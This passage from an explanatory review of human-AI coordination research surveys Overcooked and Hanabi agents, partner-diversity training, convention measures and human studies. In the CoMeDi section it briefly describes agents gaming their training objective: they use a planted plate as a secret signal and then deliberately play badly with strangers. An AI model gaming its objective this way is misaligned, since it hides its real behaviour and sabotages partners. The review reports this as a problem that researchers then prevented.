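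Strouse and colleagues tested this with *Fictitious Co-Play*, which uses varied partners and no human data. They trained 32 self-play agents separately, so that each could develop its own way of playing. They saved copies of each agent at the start of training, when it had reached half its final reward, and at the end, which gave them beginners, average players and experts. They then froze these copies and trained a new agent to play well with all of them. Because the copies couldn't learn, the new agent had to adapt to them.

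Training with beginners was essential. When paired with a human proxy, the Fictitious Co-Play agent's team averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained solely with fully trained partners. When paired with a partner that acted almost at random, the team averaged 8.6 deliveries if the agent had trained with beginners and 1.0 if it hadn't. Varying the training partners' network design helped a little, but only when there were no beginners. The agent also beat one trained with a model cloned from human play, even when the test partner was another such model. In a study with 114 people, it again scored higher, and the participants preferred it.

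The human model in this comparison was weak, so the result supports the rival explanation less strongly than it first appears. Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen and split them between the training clone and the proxy, while Carroll and colleagues split 12 to 17 per kitchen.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared training on human data with training on simulated populations, and reached the opposite conclusion. Agents trained on human data did better with real players, especially in a new and more complicated kitchen. In their method, GAMMA, one network compresses each recorded game into a short list of numbers that should capture the player's style, and a second network uses these numbers to imitate the player. The program draws a new list for every training game, which gives the agent a new partner.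 When players differ in which side they pass on, a simple clone of them all switches between sides, but a GAMMA partner can keep to one side for the whole game. The method improved results whether the recordings came from people or from simulated agents.

The two explanations are also less separate than they seem. An agent that trains with a pool of partners $P$ learns the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim P}\,U(\pi,\sigma),$$

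where $U(\pi,\sigma)$ is again the average reward with partner $\sigma$. The pool takes the place of the single partner model. Adding partners gives the agent more practice, but it also changes the assumption about who the human might be. The agent can still fail if nobody in the pool resembles its user.

### A partner who wants tomato soup

Yu and colleagues found such a failure in a kitchen they call Distant Tomato. Customers order soups of three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away, so onion soup earns points faster. When the researchers ran Fictitious Co-Play in this kitchen, every partner in the pool learned to cook only onion soup. The final agent therefore never practised with a partner that made tomato soup. When a human partner began a tomato soup, the agent added onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing.

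Every partner in that pool was playing for the game's score. *Hidden-Utility Self-Play*, the remedy of Yu and colleagues, gives some partners a different goal:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\phi(s,a_1,a_2)^{\top}w.$$

Here $s$ is the state of the kitchen, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two chefs' actions. The vector $\phi$ records which events have just happened, such as someone picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and the vector $w$ sets how much the partner likes or dislikes each event. The program draws $w$ at random, then trains a partner to maximise $R_w$ alongside a teammate that maximises the real score. A partner that strongly dislikes handling onions, for example, might cook only tomatoes. After many draws, the program discards partners whose games contain nearly the same events as another partner's. The agent trained with all 36 partners in the final pool, half of which had hidden preferences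 and half of which played for the score.

In Distant Tomato, with a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 15.6 points and the new agent 277.9. Yu and colleagues had made sure that no scripted partner matched any policy in the training pool. They then tested the agents with 60 volunteers, 12 per kitchen if the groups were equal. The Fictitious Co-Play agent put the wrong ingredient into a pot of tomatoes 0.37 times per game and never added a tomato to one. The new agent made 0.21 such mistakes per game and added a tomato correctly 1.41 times. When people chose onions, the two scored almost the same (343.65 and 340.3), so preparing for tomato cooks barely lowered the new agent's score with onion cooks.

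A test with models that imitate human players would hardly have revealed this problem. The available models came from kitchens without tomatoes, and both methods scored about 160 with them in Coordination Ring. The best previously published scores with these models were 92.7 and 107.3, depending on which chef the AI controlled. Yu and colleagues had trained their own version of Fictitious Co-Play, so training details can matter more than the choice between the two methods. Comparing scores from different papers is therefore risky.

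Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed human policy there is a hidden reward under which that policy is part of an equilibrium. The proof doesn't cover people who adapt, and it doesn't ensure that random weights on a short list of events will produce the right partner. The method needs no recordings of people, but its designer still has to decide which events a person might care about.

### Conventions that don't fit together

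Another way to choose partners is to look for ones that can't work together. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that two teams may move through a kitchen differently and still divide the work in the same way. A chef from one team could then join the other without trouble, so training with both teaches an agent little. Their method, CoMeDi, looks for conventions that do badly in *cross-play*, which pairs agents that didn't train together. Each new convention $\pi_n$ minimises the loss

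$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_n)=-J(\pi_n,\pi_n)+\alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*)-\beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

where $J(\pi_n,\pi_n)$ is its average reward with itself, and $J(\pi_n,\pi^*)$ is its average reward with $\pi^*$, the most compatible of the conventions already found. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, so the convention should score highly with itself and poorly with the others.

Without the last term, agents can satisfy this goal by cheating. A chef might put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. A partner with the same training picks it up, and they cook normally. If the plate stays where it is, the chef treats its partner as a stranger and deliberately plays badly. The two conventions then look incompatible, although they may divide the work identically. Sarkar and colleagues prevent this with *mixed-play*, whose average reward is $J_M$. These games begin with a random mixture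 of actions from self-play and cross-play, then switch without warning to self-play, and only the second part counts toward the reward. The chef can therefore no longer infer from an untouched plate that sabotage will be rewarded. In a simple game where two players try to land on the same spot on a beam, the agents deliberately stepped off the beam in 16% of cross-play games when trained without mixed-play, and in none when trained with a suitable amount of it.

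Sarkar and colleagues trained an agent on eight conventions for Coordination Ring and tested it with 25 people. It averaged 3.68 points, compared with 2.08 for an agent trained by self-play, 2.24 for one whose training partners differed only statistically, and 2.48 for a version trained without mixed-play. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, also significantly lower than with the agent (p = .045). The comparison didn't include an agent trained with human data.

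The researchers also checked which conventions people had followed. Of the agent's 5,000 observations in these games, 2,349 could be clearly matched to a particular convention. Of the 25 players, 20 mostly followed the first convention, the one ordinary self-play finds. Three mostly followed the eighth and two the third, and nobody kept to a single convention throughout. The self-play agent therefore seems to have had roughly the right convention for most people, yet it scored worst, perhaps because it couldn't cope when they departed from it. The classification is only suggestive, though, because the agent's own behaviour affected what it saw.

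### New kitchens as well as new partners

All these agents trained in the same kitchen they were tested in. Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on many layouts, because it then couldn't rely on habits that work in only one of them. Later researchers did this with self-play and found that it helped with human partners too. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) then combined varied kitchens with varied partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*.

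Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), first trains self-play agents across a very large number of computer-generated kitchens and saves each agent early, midway and late in training. A new agent then trains with six of these agents and their earlier versions, again in changing kitchens. The new agent must also predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. That depends partly on what its partner does, so the agent has to learn something about its partner to predict correctly.

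In a simpler task, two agents score by meeting at either of two goals. With new goal positions and an unfamiliar partner, an agent trained by self-play on varied positions scored about half as much as CECP. Varying the positions alone had not stopped self-play agents from forming conventions about which goal to choose.

Zhang and colleagues then asked 73 people to play in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played 200 steps with each of six agents, including Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and self-play on varied kitchens. CECP scored significantly higher than all the others, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and the single-kitchen agents had trained in the one where they were tested. Participants also rated CECP the most adaptable, and found that it was less frustrating and got in their way less often.

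This is the best evidence so far for the rival explanation, because CECP learned to work with people without training on human play. The range of partners alone doesn't explain its success. The researchers measured how much the partners' choices of action differed in each training pool, and CECP's pool scored 0.299, slightly below Fictitious Co-Play's 0.309 and well below CoMeDi's 0.429.

But CECP also learned to model its partner. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately in games that went well. Its internal state also carried information about the partner's skill, which changed how it acted. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the nearer pot needs two onions and the farther pot needs one. With a well-trained partner, the agent used the nearer pot, apparently counting on the partner to bring the last onion, but with a beginner it tended to complete the farther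 pot itself. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores when separately trained agents played together, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test that version with people. They also didn't include an agent trained on human data, so the study doesn't show whether such data would improve CECP.

### Does predicting the partner help?

A different team, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), tested prediction more directly in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*. They had a language model, GPT-4o, write an agent's policy as if-then rules. One set of rules predicts the partner's next task. For instance, if the partner has just picked up an onion, the rules predict that the partner will put it in a pot. A second set uses the prediction to choose the agent's task. If a soup is ready and the partner seems likely to deliver it, the agent can fetch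 onions for the next one. GPT-4o revised the rules over ten rounds of practice with an artificial partner, and after that the agent ran without GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues compared this agent with two variants. In one, the language model wrote prediction rules before the action rules, but the action rules didn't use the predictions. The other had no prediction rules. With 20 volunteers, the full version had the highest average reward in all five kitchens, the version with unused predictions came second, and the version without predictions came last. Not every difference was significant, and 20 people spread over five kitchens is a small sample.

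The results with unfamiliar artificial partners were less clear. The table shows the average reward over 400 steps, averaged over the two starting roles, and includes self-play and Fictitious Co-Play for comparison.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Rules, no prediction | Rules, prediction unused | Rules, prediction used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 156 | 173 | 167 | 176 | 181 |
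| Coordination Ring | 116 | 137 | 155 | 169 | 164 |
| Counter Circuit | 33 | 40 | 106 | 112 | 117 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 171 | 156 | 251 | 262 | 257 |
| Forced Coordination | 21 | 38 | 47 | 55 | 49 |

In three kitchens, the agent did better when it ignored its predictions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that artificial partners can be hard to predict, and an agent that acts on a wrong prediction may do worse than one that makes none. The same prediction rules probably suit people better, since someone who has just picked up an onion usually puts it in a pot. Making predictions without using them improved the score in every kitchen, which suggests that the language model wrote better rules for action after reasoning about the partner.

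However, prediction accounts for only a small part of the lead over the other methods. Even without it, the rules scored more than twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play in Counter Circuit. These agents start with a language model's general knowledge of how to divide up kitchen work, and a separate program handles their movement. The full version also struggled in one role in Forced Coordination, where its rules could pick up one training partner's habits about when to leave an onion or a dish on the counter.

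### High scores without coordination

Most of these studies measure cooperation by the team's score, but a person can often score without any help. When Carroll and colleagues filtered their recordings, they estimated that one person alone could earn about 180 points in 1,200 steps of Counter Circuit, or about 60 in 400. The self-play agents in the table averaged 33 there with artificial partners, which is less than the estimate for one person alone. Even a score well above 60 doesn't prove coordination, because two chefs can each make soup while ignoring each other.

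*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks by whether one player could finish them alone. Cooperation is *required* in Forced Coordination because neither chef can make soup alone. It is *non-required* in Counter Circuit, where one chef can do everything while the other stands idle.

To measure cooperation separately from the score, the researchers describe each action by what must be true before it and what it makes true. An *interdependence* occurs when one player's action makes true something that the other player's later action needs. For example, one chef puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The interdependence is *constructive* if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the chefs haven't just passed it back and forth.

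Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, to play with four agents. Two used Fictitious Co-Play and hidden-preference training. The others, MEP and COLE, also learn from varied pools of artificial partners. The table shows the average score, the number of constructive interdependences per game, and the share of the human's offers that the agent didn't take up. An offer is any action that could set up an interdependence, such as leaving an onion on the counter.

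| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| Hidden-preference training | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

In Forced Coordination, the score and the number of constructive interdependences rose together (r = 0.81), partly because every soup there needs several items to cross the counter. In Counter Circuit, the correlation was only 0.19, so the score is a weak indicator of whether the two chefs were helping each other. The best agent there scored 76 points with fewer than two constructive interdependences per game.

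In Counter Circuit, the agents did no better with a scripted partner that only supplied onions over the counter. COLE produced 0.60 constructive interdependences and MEP 0.83, while a teammate that always cooperated would have produced 4.4 with COLE's partner and 6.6 with MEP's. The other two agents produced none and scored nothing. Yu and colleagues had found that agents trained with hidden-preference training passed more onions over this counter than rival agents when playing with people, so an agent can learn to pass onions in some situations and fail to respond in others.

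The measure can count an onion as an offer when a person only put it down to free their hands. It also misses coordination that involves no shared object, such as keeping out of each other's way in a corridor or agreeing to use one pot each. A low number in Counter Circuit therefore shows that the chefs rarely built on each other's work, but they may still have coordinated in other ways. The ignored offers are harder to justify, because passing onions over the counter is the faster method in this kitchen and the agents turned down most of their chances to use it.

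The agents' training had given them little reason to learn this. Passing an onion helps only if the partner picks it up, while carrying it around works with any partner, so agents that learn by trial and error tend to learn to carry it. Biswas and colleagues retrained three of the four methods with a bonus for constructive interdependences, weighted at 0.3 relative to the game's reward. The number of interdependences rose steadily during training, but the scores stayed about the same. The researchers didn't report testing the retrained agents with people.

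## What do human Hanabi players do that agents do not expect?

People surprised the agents in *Overcooked* by where they went and what they cooked, and Hanabi players can also surprise an agent by what their hints imply. An experienced player may play a card that no hint has pointed to, because a hint about a different card implied that it was safe to play. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measured how much people rely on such implied meanings and compared these people with a family of artificial agents.

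### The convention gap

Their measure is the *convention gap*, which Fukushima and colleagues had introduced a month earlier. Whenever someone plays a card, a program calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards that the player can see. Over $N$ plays,

$$\text{convention gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i,$$

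where $\hat p_i$ is the calculated probability for play $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded.

In an example from Fukushima and colleagues, a player knows that a card is red or blue and that it isn't a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. Eight unseen cards match the hints, and three of them are playable, so playing the card should succeed 37.5% of the time. If players succeed with such cards much more often than that, the literal content of the hints can't explain it.

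Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what has happened in the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap shows that the partner's choices revealed more than their literal content. It doesn't prove that the players shared a convention, because a partner who tends to point out playable cards also produces a positive gap.

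In 425 games between people on the online platform hanab.live, the literal prediction was that 31.4% of plays would fail, but only 5.3% did, a gap of 26.16 percentage points. The artificial agents were trained with off-belief learning (explained below), which produces agents at successive levels. Level 1 agents learn to take hints literally, and agents at each later level can read more into them. The agents' gaps were 1.57 points at level 1, 12.40 at level 2, 16.91 at level 3, 19.88 at level 4 and 21.68 at level 5.

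A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Level 5 averaged 24.16 points per game with copies of itself, while the human games averaged 18.52. People and level 5 behaved alike in level 5's most common situation, playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it. Read literally, the hint gives the card's colour but not its number, so playing the card is reckless. On that reading, the expected failure rate for level 5's plays was 41.1%, but the actual rate was 0.8%. This gap of 40.3 percentage points almost equals the human gap of 40.9, so both seem to treat a fresh colour hint as an instruction to play.

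### Hints about one card that mean another

Human players differ from agents mainly in using what Fukushima and Puphal call *indirect reference*, where a hint points to one card and the player who receives it plays another. Suppose no stack has got beyond 1, and a player points out their partner's 3. The 3 can't be played yet, so the partner looks for a reason for the hint. If the two share the right convention, the partner infers that an agreed position in their own hand holds the missing 2, and plays it unseen. This two-player move is similar to the finesse, in which Beth played a 1 because Ann had told Carl about his 2.

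In the human games, players made 193 plays of a card that no hint had touched, immediately after a colour hint about a different card. The literal prediction was that 69.6% of these plays would fail, but 5.7% did, a gap of 63.9 percentage points. No level of off-belief learning came close to that gap, and level 5's was 6.1 points. Level 5 also rarely made plays that followed a hint about another card. They made up 0.5% of its plays, compared with about 4% of human plays.

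Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may be unable to represent such hints. The agent at each level interprets hints as if the agent one level below had given them. If no lower-level agent uses a hint about one card to indicate another card, the next agent has no reason to interpret a hint that way.

The human players had help from a community called the H-Group, which publishes and teaches a system of Hanabi conventions, including the finesse, and whose members play on hanab.live. Near-strangers, who had played one recorded game together and hardly appeared elsewhere in the data, already had a gap of 22.1 points, compared with 26.6 for pairs with five or more games, so they apparently arrived with a shared system rather than working one out together. The results therefore describe people who have studied conventions, and a casual player might do none of this. A second collection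 of 1,858 games gave a similar gap of 27.62 points, but it came from the same platform and community.

People also seem to read intentions into an artificial partner's hints. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,035 games in which people played with one of three rule-based agents, chosen at random for each game. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, chose hints to prompt a particular action from the person. The third, Outer, gave informative hints without aiming at a particular action. People took similar risks with all three. Taking the hints literally, the cards they played had a 38% to 41% chance of failing. But their plays failed 14.4% of the time with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer. Two participants supplied more than half of the plays, but the difference remained without them and also appeared when each person's results were compared across agents. One explanation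 is that people kept treating hints as suggestions to play, even when the agent hadn't chosen them for that purpose.

### Other-Play

Agent designers have tried to prevent such misunderstandings through training. Other-Play, a 2020 method described in *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), uses a game's *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling the game that change nothing important. For example, swapping the words "red" and "blue" in Hanabi would leave the rules and scores the same. A code in which "red" means "play your newest card" is therefore no better than one in which "blue" means it, and two agents that learn separately may choose different codes.

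Other-Play trains an agent with copies of itself whose labels have been shuffled:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,U(\pi,\phi(\pi)).$$

Here $\phi$ is a randomly chosen symmetry, and $\phi(\pi)$ is the policy $\pi$ with its labels changed by that symmetry. If the agent ties a message to the word "red", its relabelled partner usually ties the message to another colour, so the code fails. The agent scores higher by learning behaviour that works under any labelling.

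In a small constructed example, two players each pull one of three levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match on either of the first two levers scores 1, and a match on the third scores 0.9. A self-play agent can settle on either of the better levers and score 1 with its copy, but two such agents trained separately match only half the time. Other-Play treats the two equal levers as interchangeable, so choosing either scores 0.5 on average. An Other-Play agent therefore chooses the 0.9 lever, as does any other agent trained this way.

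*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that Other-Play needs the designer to supply the game's symmetries, which are computationally hard to find. Other-Play also leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. Colours are interchangeable with each other but not with numbers, so agents can still agree that a number hint means "play this card". In the paper's example, the red stack has reached 2 and the partner has just drawn the red 3. The agent names the number 3, and the partner concludes that the card is playable. A partner that uses colour hints for this purpose won't understand. With such a partner, Other-Play agents averaged 4.05 points, compared with 24.14 with copies of themselves.

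### Off-belief learning

SPARTA used the same blueprint to interpret a partner's past actions and to predict future ones. Off-belief learning uses a different policy for each. At level 1, the agent interprets the past as if everyone had acted at random, but plans the future as if everyone will play well. The value of an action $a$ is

$$Q(a\mid\tau^i)=\sum_{\tau}B_{\pi_0}(\tau\mid\tau^i)\,\Big(R(\tau,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big]\Big).$$

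Here $\tau^i$ and $\tau$ mean the same as in SPARTA's formulas, and $\tau'$ is the history after the action. $B_{\pi_0}$ is the belief that would be correct if everyone had followed the random policy $\pi_0$. $R$ is the immediate reward, and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the value of continuing with $\pi_1$, the policy the agent is learning.

If a random player says that a card is green, the card is certainly green, but the choice of hint reveals nothing about whether it is playable. For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues turned this into a training procedure:

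1. Train a network to predict a player's hidden hand from games between random players.
2. At each turn of a training game, use this network to draw an imagined hand that fits what the player has seen.
3. Try the chosen action in the imagined game, and let the partner reply using the policy the agent is learning.
4. Update the agent's estimate of the action's value, using the points from these moves and the estimated value of what follows.
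5. When level 1 is finished, repeat the procedure with level 1 in place of the random players to obtain level 2, and so on.

In a toy game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, which Bob can't see. She can switch on a light at no penalty, lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can guess the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or give up for 0.5. Self-play agents invent a code for the light. They earn 10 points when playing with their own copies, but separately trained agents playing together lose 10 about half the time, because one may use the light for "cat" and the other for "dog".

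At level 1, Bob treats the light as if Alice had operated it at random. Both animals remain equally likely, so a guess is worth 0 on average and he gives up for 0.5. Alice can foresee this, so she values using the light at 0.5, ending the game at 1, and removing the barrier at $10-5=5$. She removes the barrier, and does so with any partner trained the same way. If she had also expected Bob's *future* actions to be random, she would have ended the game for 1, because he would not have used what he saw.

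Hu and colleagues prove that the method has only one solution for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Separate training runs should therefore produce compatible agents, and in Hanabi they nearly did. The table shows average scores with four kinds of partner. SAD is a self-play method with a different network design, so its scores are only roughly comparable.

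| Agent | Its own copy | Another training run | Agent that hints by colour | Clone of human play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

### What level 1 gives up

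Because level 1 reads hints literally, it scores about three points less per game with its own copy than level 4 does. It has to use hints to establish facts, and it knows both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards it plays. It also ignores what a partner's silence suggests. If a partner usually points out playable cards, a card that the partner has never mentioned is less likely to be playable. Fukushima and Puphal found that when level 1 played its newest card without any hint about it, the play failed 13.9 percentage points more often than the literal prediction.

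Literal play isn't safe with every partner either, because the partner may infer more from level 1's hint than its literal content. About 1% of level 5's plays failed when its own copy had just hinted the card by colour, compared with 13.3% when level 1 gave the colour hint. Level 1 and level 5 together averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scored with its own copy in the same study. This is the same problem as the red hint, except that here the designers know exactly what each player assumes.

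Level 1 also can't benefit from a convention that develops during a game. If a person has used colour hints to mean "play this" ten times in a row, level 1 still treats the eleventh as random. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture people's ability to adapt to each other within a game.

### Staying close to human play

In the piKL3 paper, Hu and colleagues start from recorded human games instead. Their agent builds on Jacob and colleagues' method of making search favour human-like moves, which chooses actions according to

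$$P(a)\propto\pi_{\text{anc}}(a\mid\tau^i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(\tau^i,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

The *anchor* $\pi_{\text{anc}}$ is the policy the agent should stay close to, $Q$ is the search's estimate of the action's value, and $\lambda$ controls how much the anchor matters. Suppose people choose hint A with probability 0.6 and hint B with probability 0.1, but the search's estimate for B is half a point higher. The formula makes A almost 5 times as likely as B when $\lambda=2$, but B about 25 times as likely as A when $\lambda=0.1$.

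The first of the method's three steps is to build a better human model. A clone trained on about 235,000 games from the website Board Game Arena did not match strong players well. Hu and colleagues generated 250,000 new games using search anchored to the clone, varied $\lambda$ to represent different skill levels, and trained a new model on the results. Paired with a copy of itself, the new model averaged between 21.81 and 22.66 points, depending on the skill setting, compared with 19.72 for the original clone.

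In the second step, an agent learned a best response to this model by reinforcement learning, with a small bonus for moves to which the original clone gave high probability. Without this bonus, an agent that trains with an imperfect human model may learn strange moves that make the model play better but would only confuse a real person.

In the third step, the agent uses Learned Belief Search during the game to look for better moves, assuming its partner will follow the improved human model. A strong anchor keeps the agent close to the policy from the second step unless another move looks much better. This step is meant to prevent serious mistakes in situations that training didn't cover.

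### Two experiments with people

Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with a baseline agent that had learned a best response to the plain clone, without anchoring or search. They recruited 56 testers of varying skill through social media and board game forums. Each tester was due to play, in random order, with both agents and with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. There was no chat, the usernames were random, and the agents paused before moving so that testers couldn't easily tell who was human. The table shows the average scores, grouped by the testers' self-rated skill.

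| Testers | With a human expert | With the baseline agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The difference between the two agents was not significant. The overall averages have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the agents' lead over the human experts is also uncertain.

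In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games, knowing which one they were playing with. They averaged 21.21 points with the baseline over 111 games and 22.23 with piKL3 over 113 games (p = 0.097). The share of perfect games was 22.5% with the baseline and 31.9% with piKL3 (p = 0.058). Both results favour piKL3, but neither is significant at the 5% level. The researchers lacked the resources to test the three steps separately with people, so it isn't clear which of them helped.

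### Why experts did badly with strangers

The human experts averaged 23.14 points with other experts and 9.12 with beginners. Beginners make more mistakes, but that can't fully explain the gap, since the same beginners averaged more than 14 points with either agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts can predict each other more easily because they know the same few sets of conventions. An expert who expects a stranger to know those conventions is also relying on a partner model, which can be as wrong as a program's.

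Near-strangers on hanab.live read each other's hints well because they had learned the same system, so playing together for the first time is not enough to cause the problem. The agents in this experiment had learned from a broader range of players on Board Game Arena, which probably suited the beginners better. The agents' advantage disappeared with expert testers, who played best with other experts.

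The experiment was also harder for the experts than their usual games. Many advanced players prefer other versions of Hanabi and mostly play with people they know, discussing their strategy afterwards. Here they couldn't talk, and each tester played only one game with an expert. Their scores measure how well experienced players guess a stranger's conventions, and two people can do better once they have talked.

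### Testing agents with imitation people

Experiments like these are expensive and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, offer human proxies as a standard test instead. They trained clones on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, all of which followed H-Group conventions. They then improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original human-like policy. Without this second stage, the clones were fragile, scoring zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games with their own copies, compared with at most 0.1% for the finished proxies.

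Researchers who enter the challenge must register their experiment in advance and get one run of 1,000 games. The proxies stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train an agent against them. Entrants can learn from only 3,079 published human games. An optional second test measures how well an agent predicts human moves. The table gives the average scores with the proxies.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
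|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not given them | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Proxies playing with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

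Off-belief learning did best with two players, although it used no human games. The amount of human data explains much of this. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained a best response to a clone of their full two-player collection, it scored 22.59, compared with 19.41 when the clone had learned only from the published games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, played only 100 games. A written description of the H-Group conventions nearly doubled its two-player score but hardly changed its three-player score. The model is from early 2025, and its result is weak evidence about current models.

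A proxy can match people's average behaviour and still lack their rarer conventions. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of human moves in unseen games and gave hints about as often as people do. But Fukushima and Puphal found that simple clones trained on the published two-player games lost the behaviour that distinguished people from off-belief agents. The human clone handled fresh colour hints well. But when it played a card after a colour hint about a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. It had learned that people sometimes play untouched cards, but not when. The missing conventions are rare in the recordings, and the small amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because an equally large set of level 5 games was enough for a clone to reproduce most of level 5's conventions.

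Fukushima and Puphal didn't test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from far more games and may have kept these conventions. If the proxies haven't kept them, an agent that can't understand a finesse would lose few points for that in the challenge, and its score would overstate how well it plays with H-Group members. Dizdarević and colleagues say the proxies still need to play with real people before they can be considered fully validated.

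### What people want from a partner

People don't necessarily prefer the partner they score highest with, although the challenge ranks agents by score. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, asked 241 people to play four games with each of two agents and then rate the teamwork. The study used eight agents, including off-belief learning at levels 1, 2 and 4, Other-Play, SmartBot and one that moved at random. The researchers couldn't include piKL3 because its models weren't public.

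The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings. Other-Play was rated about as highly as the rule-based SmartBot, even though it had one of the best average scores when the agents played with each other. Without the random agent, the correlation between the team's score and the teamwork rating was only 0.20. Some measures of the agents' behaviour in games without people, such as the variety of their actions (0.30), predicted the rating better. But these measures give one value per agent, so their correlations rest on seven agents and could easily change if more were added.

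Participants could also press a button when their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. Such a move costs the team a life, whatever the reason for it. Siu and colleagues suggest that training should discourage moves that look irrational to a person, even if they would help the team later.

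### A convention the partner wasn't using

Language models can bring human conventions to a game without being trained on it, because they have read about those conventions. They can then wrongly assume that a partner follows the same ones. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had language models play a small version of Hanabi and found that most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. In a common case, the model receiving a hint assumed that its partner was following the *Good Touch Principle*, under which players only give hints about cards that will eventually be played, but the partner wasn't. A player who makes this mistake may keep a useless card, or try to play it and lose a life.

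The models made a similar mistake in the game with the cat and the dog. Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code for the light would be arbitrary, but still treated "on" as naturally meaning "cat", while GPT-5.2 treated it as naturally meaning "dog". Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always removed the barrier, as level 1 of off-belief learning does. When Hayler and colleagues told the models that they were playing with an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the barrier in about 5% of cases instead of 75%, apparently because it expected its copy to find the same code natural. Newer models were not reliably better, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2.

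All the players in these games were language models, so the study doesn't show how often a model would make the same mistake with a person. Some people do follow the Good Touch Principle, and assuming it would help with a partner who has learned it. DeepSeek-R1 benefited from a description of the H-Group system because its partners in two-player games had learned from people who used that system. But a beginner who knows only the rules in the box may give a hint about a useless card simply because the hint is true.

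## What goes wrong in handovers when a person does not move as the robot expects?

A robot that hands someone a hammer has to decide where to hold it and when to let go while the person is still moving, whereas a Hanabi agent can finish interpreting one move before it makes the next because players take turns. *Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers*, by Strabala, Lee and colleagues, describes a handover as a physical process and a cognitive process that happen at the same time. In the physical process, the partners get close enough to transfer the object. In the cognitive process, they exchange the information that guides the transfer. The robot relies on expectations about the person in every phase of the handover.

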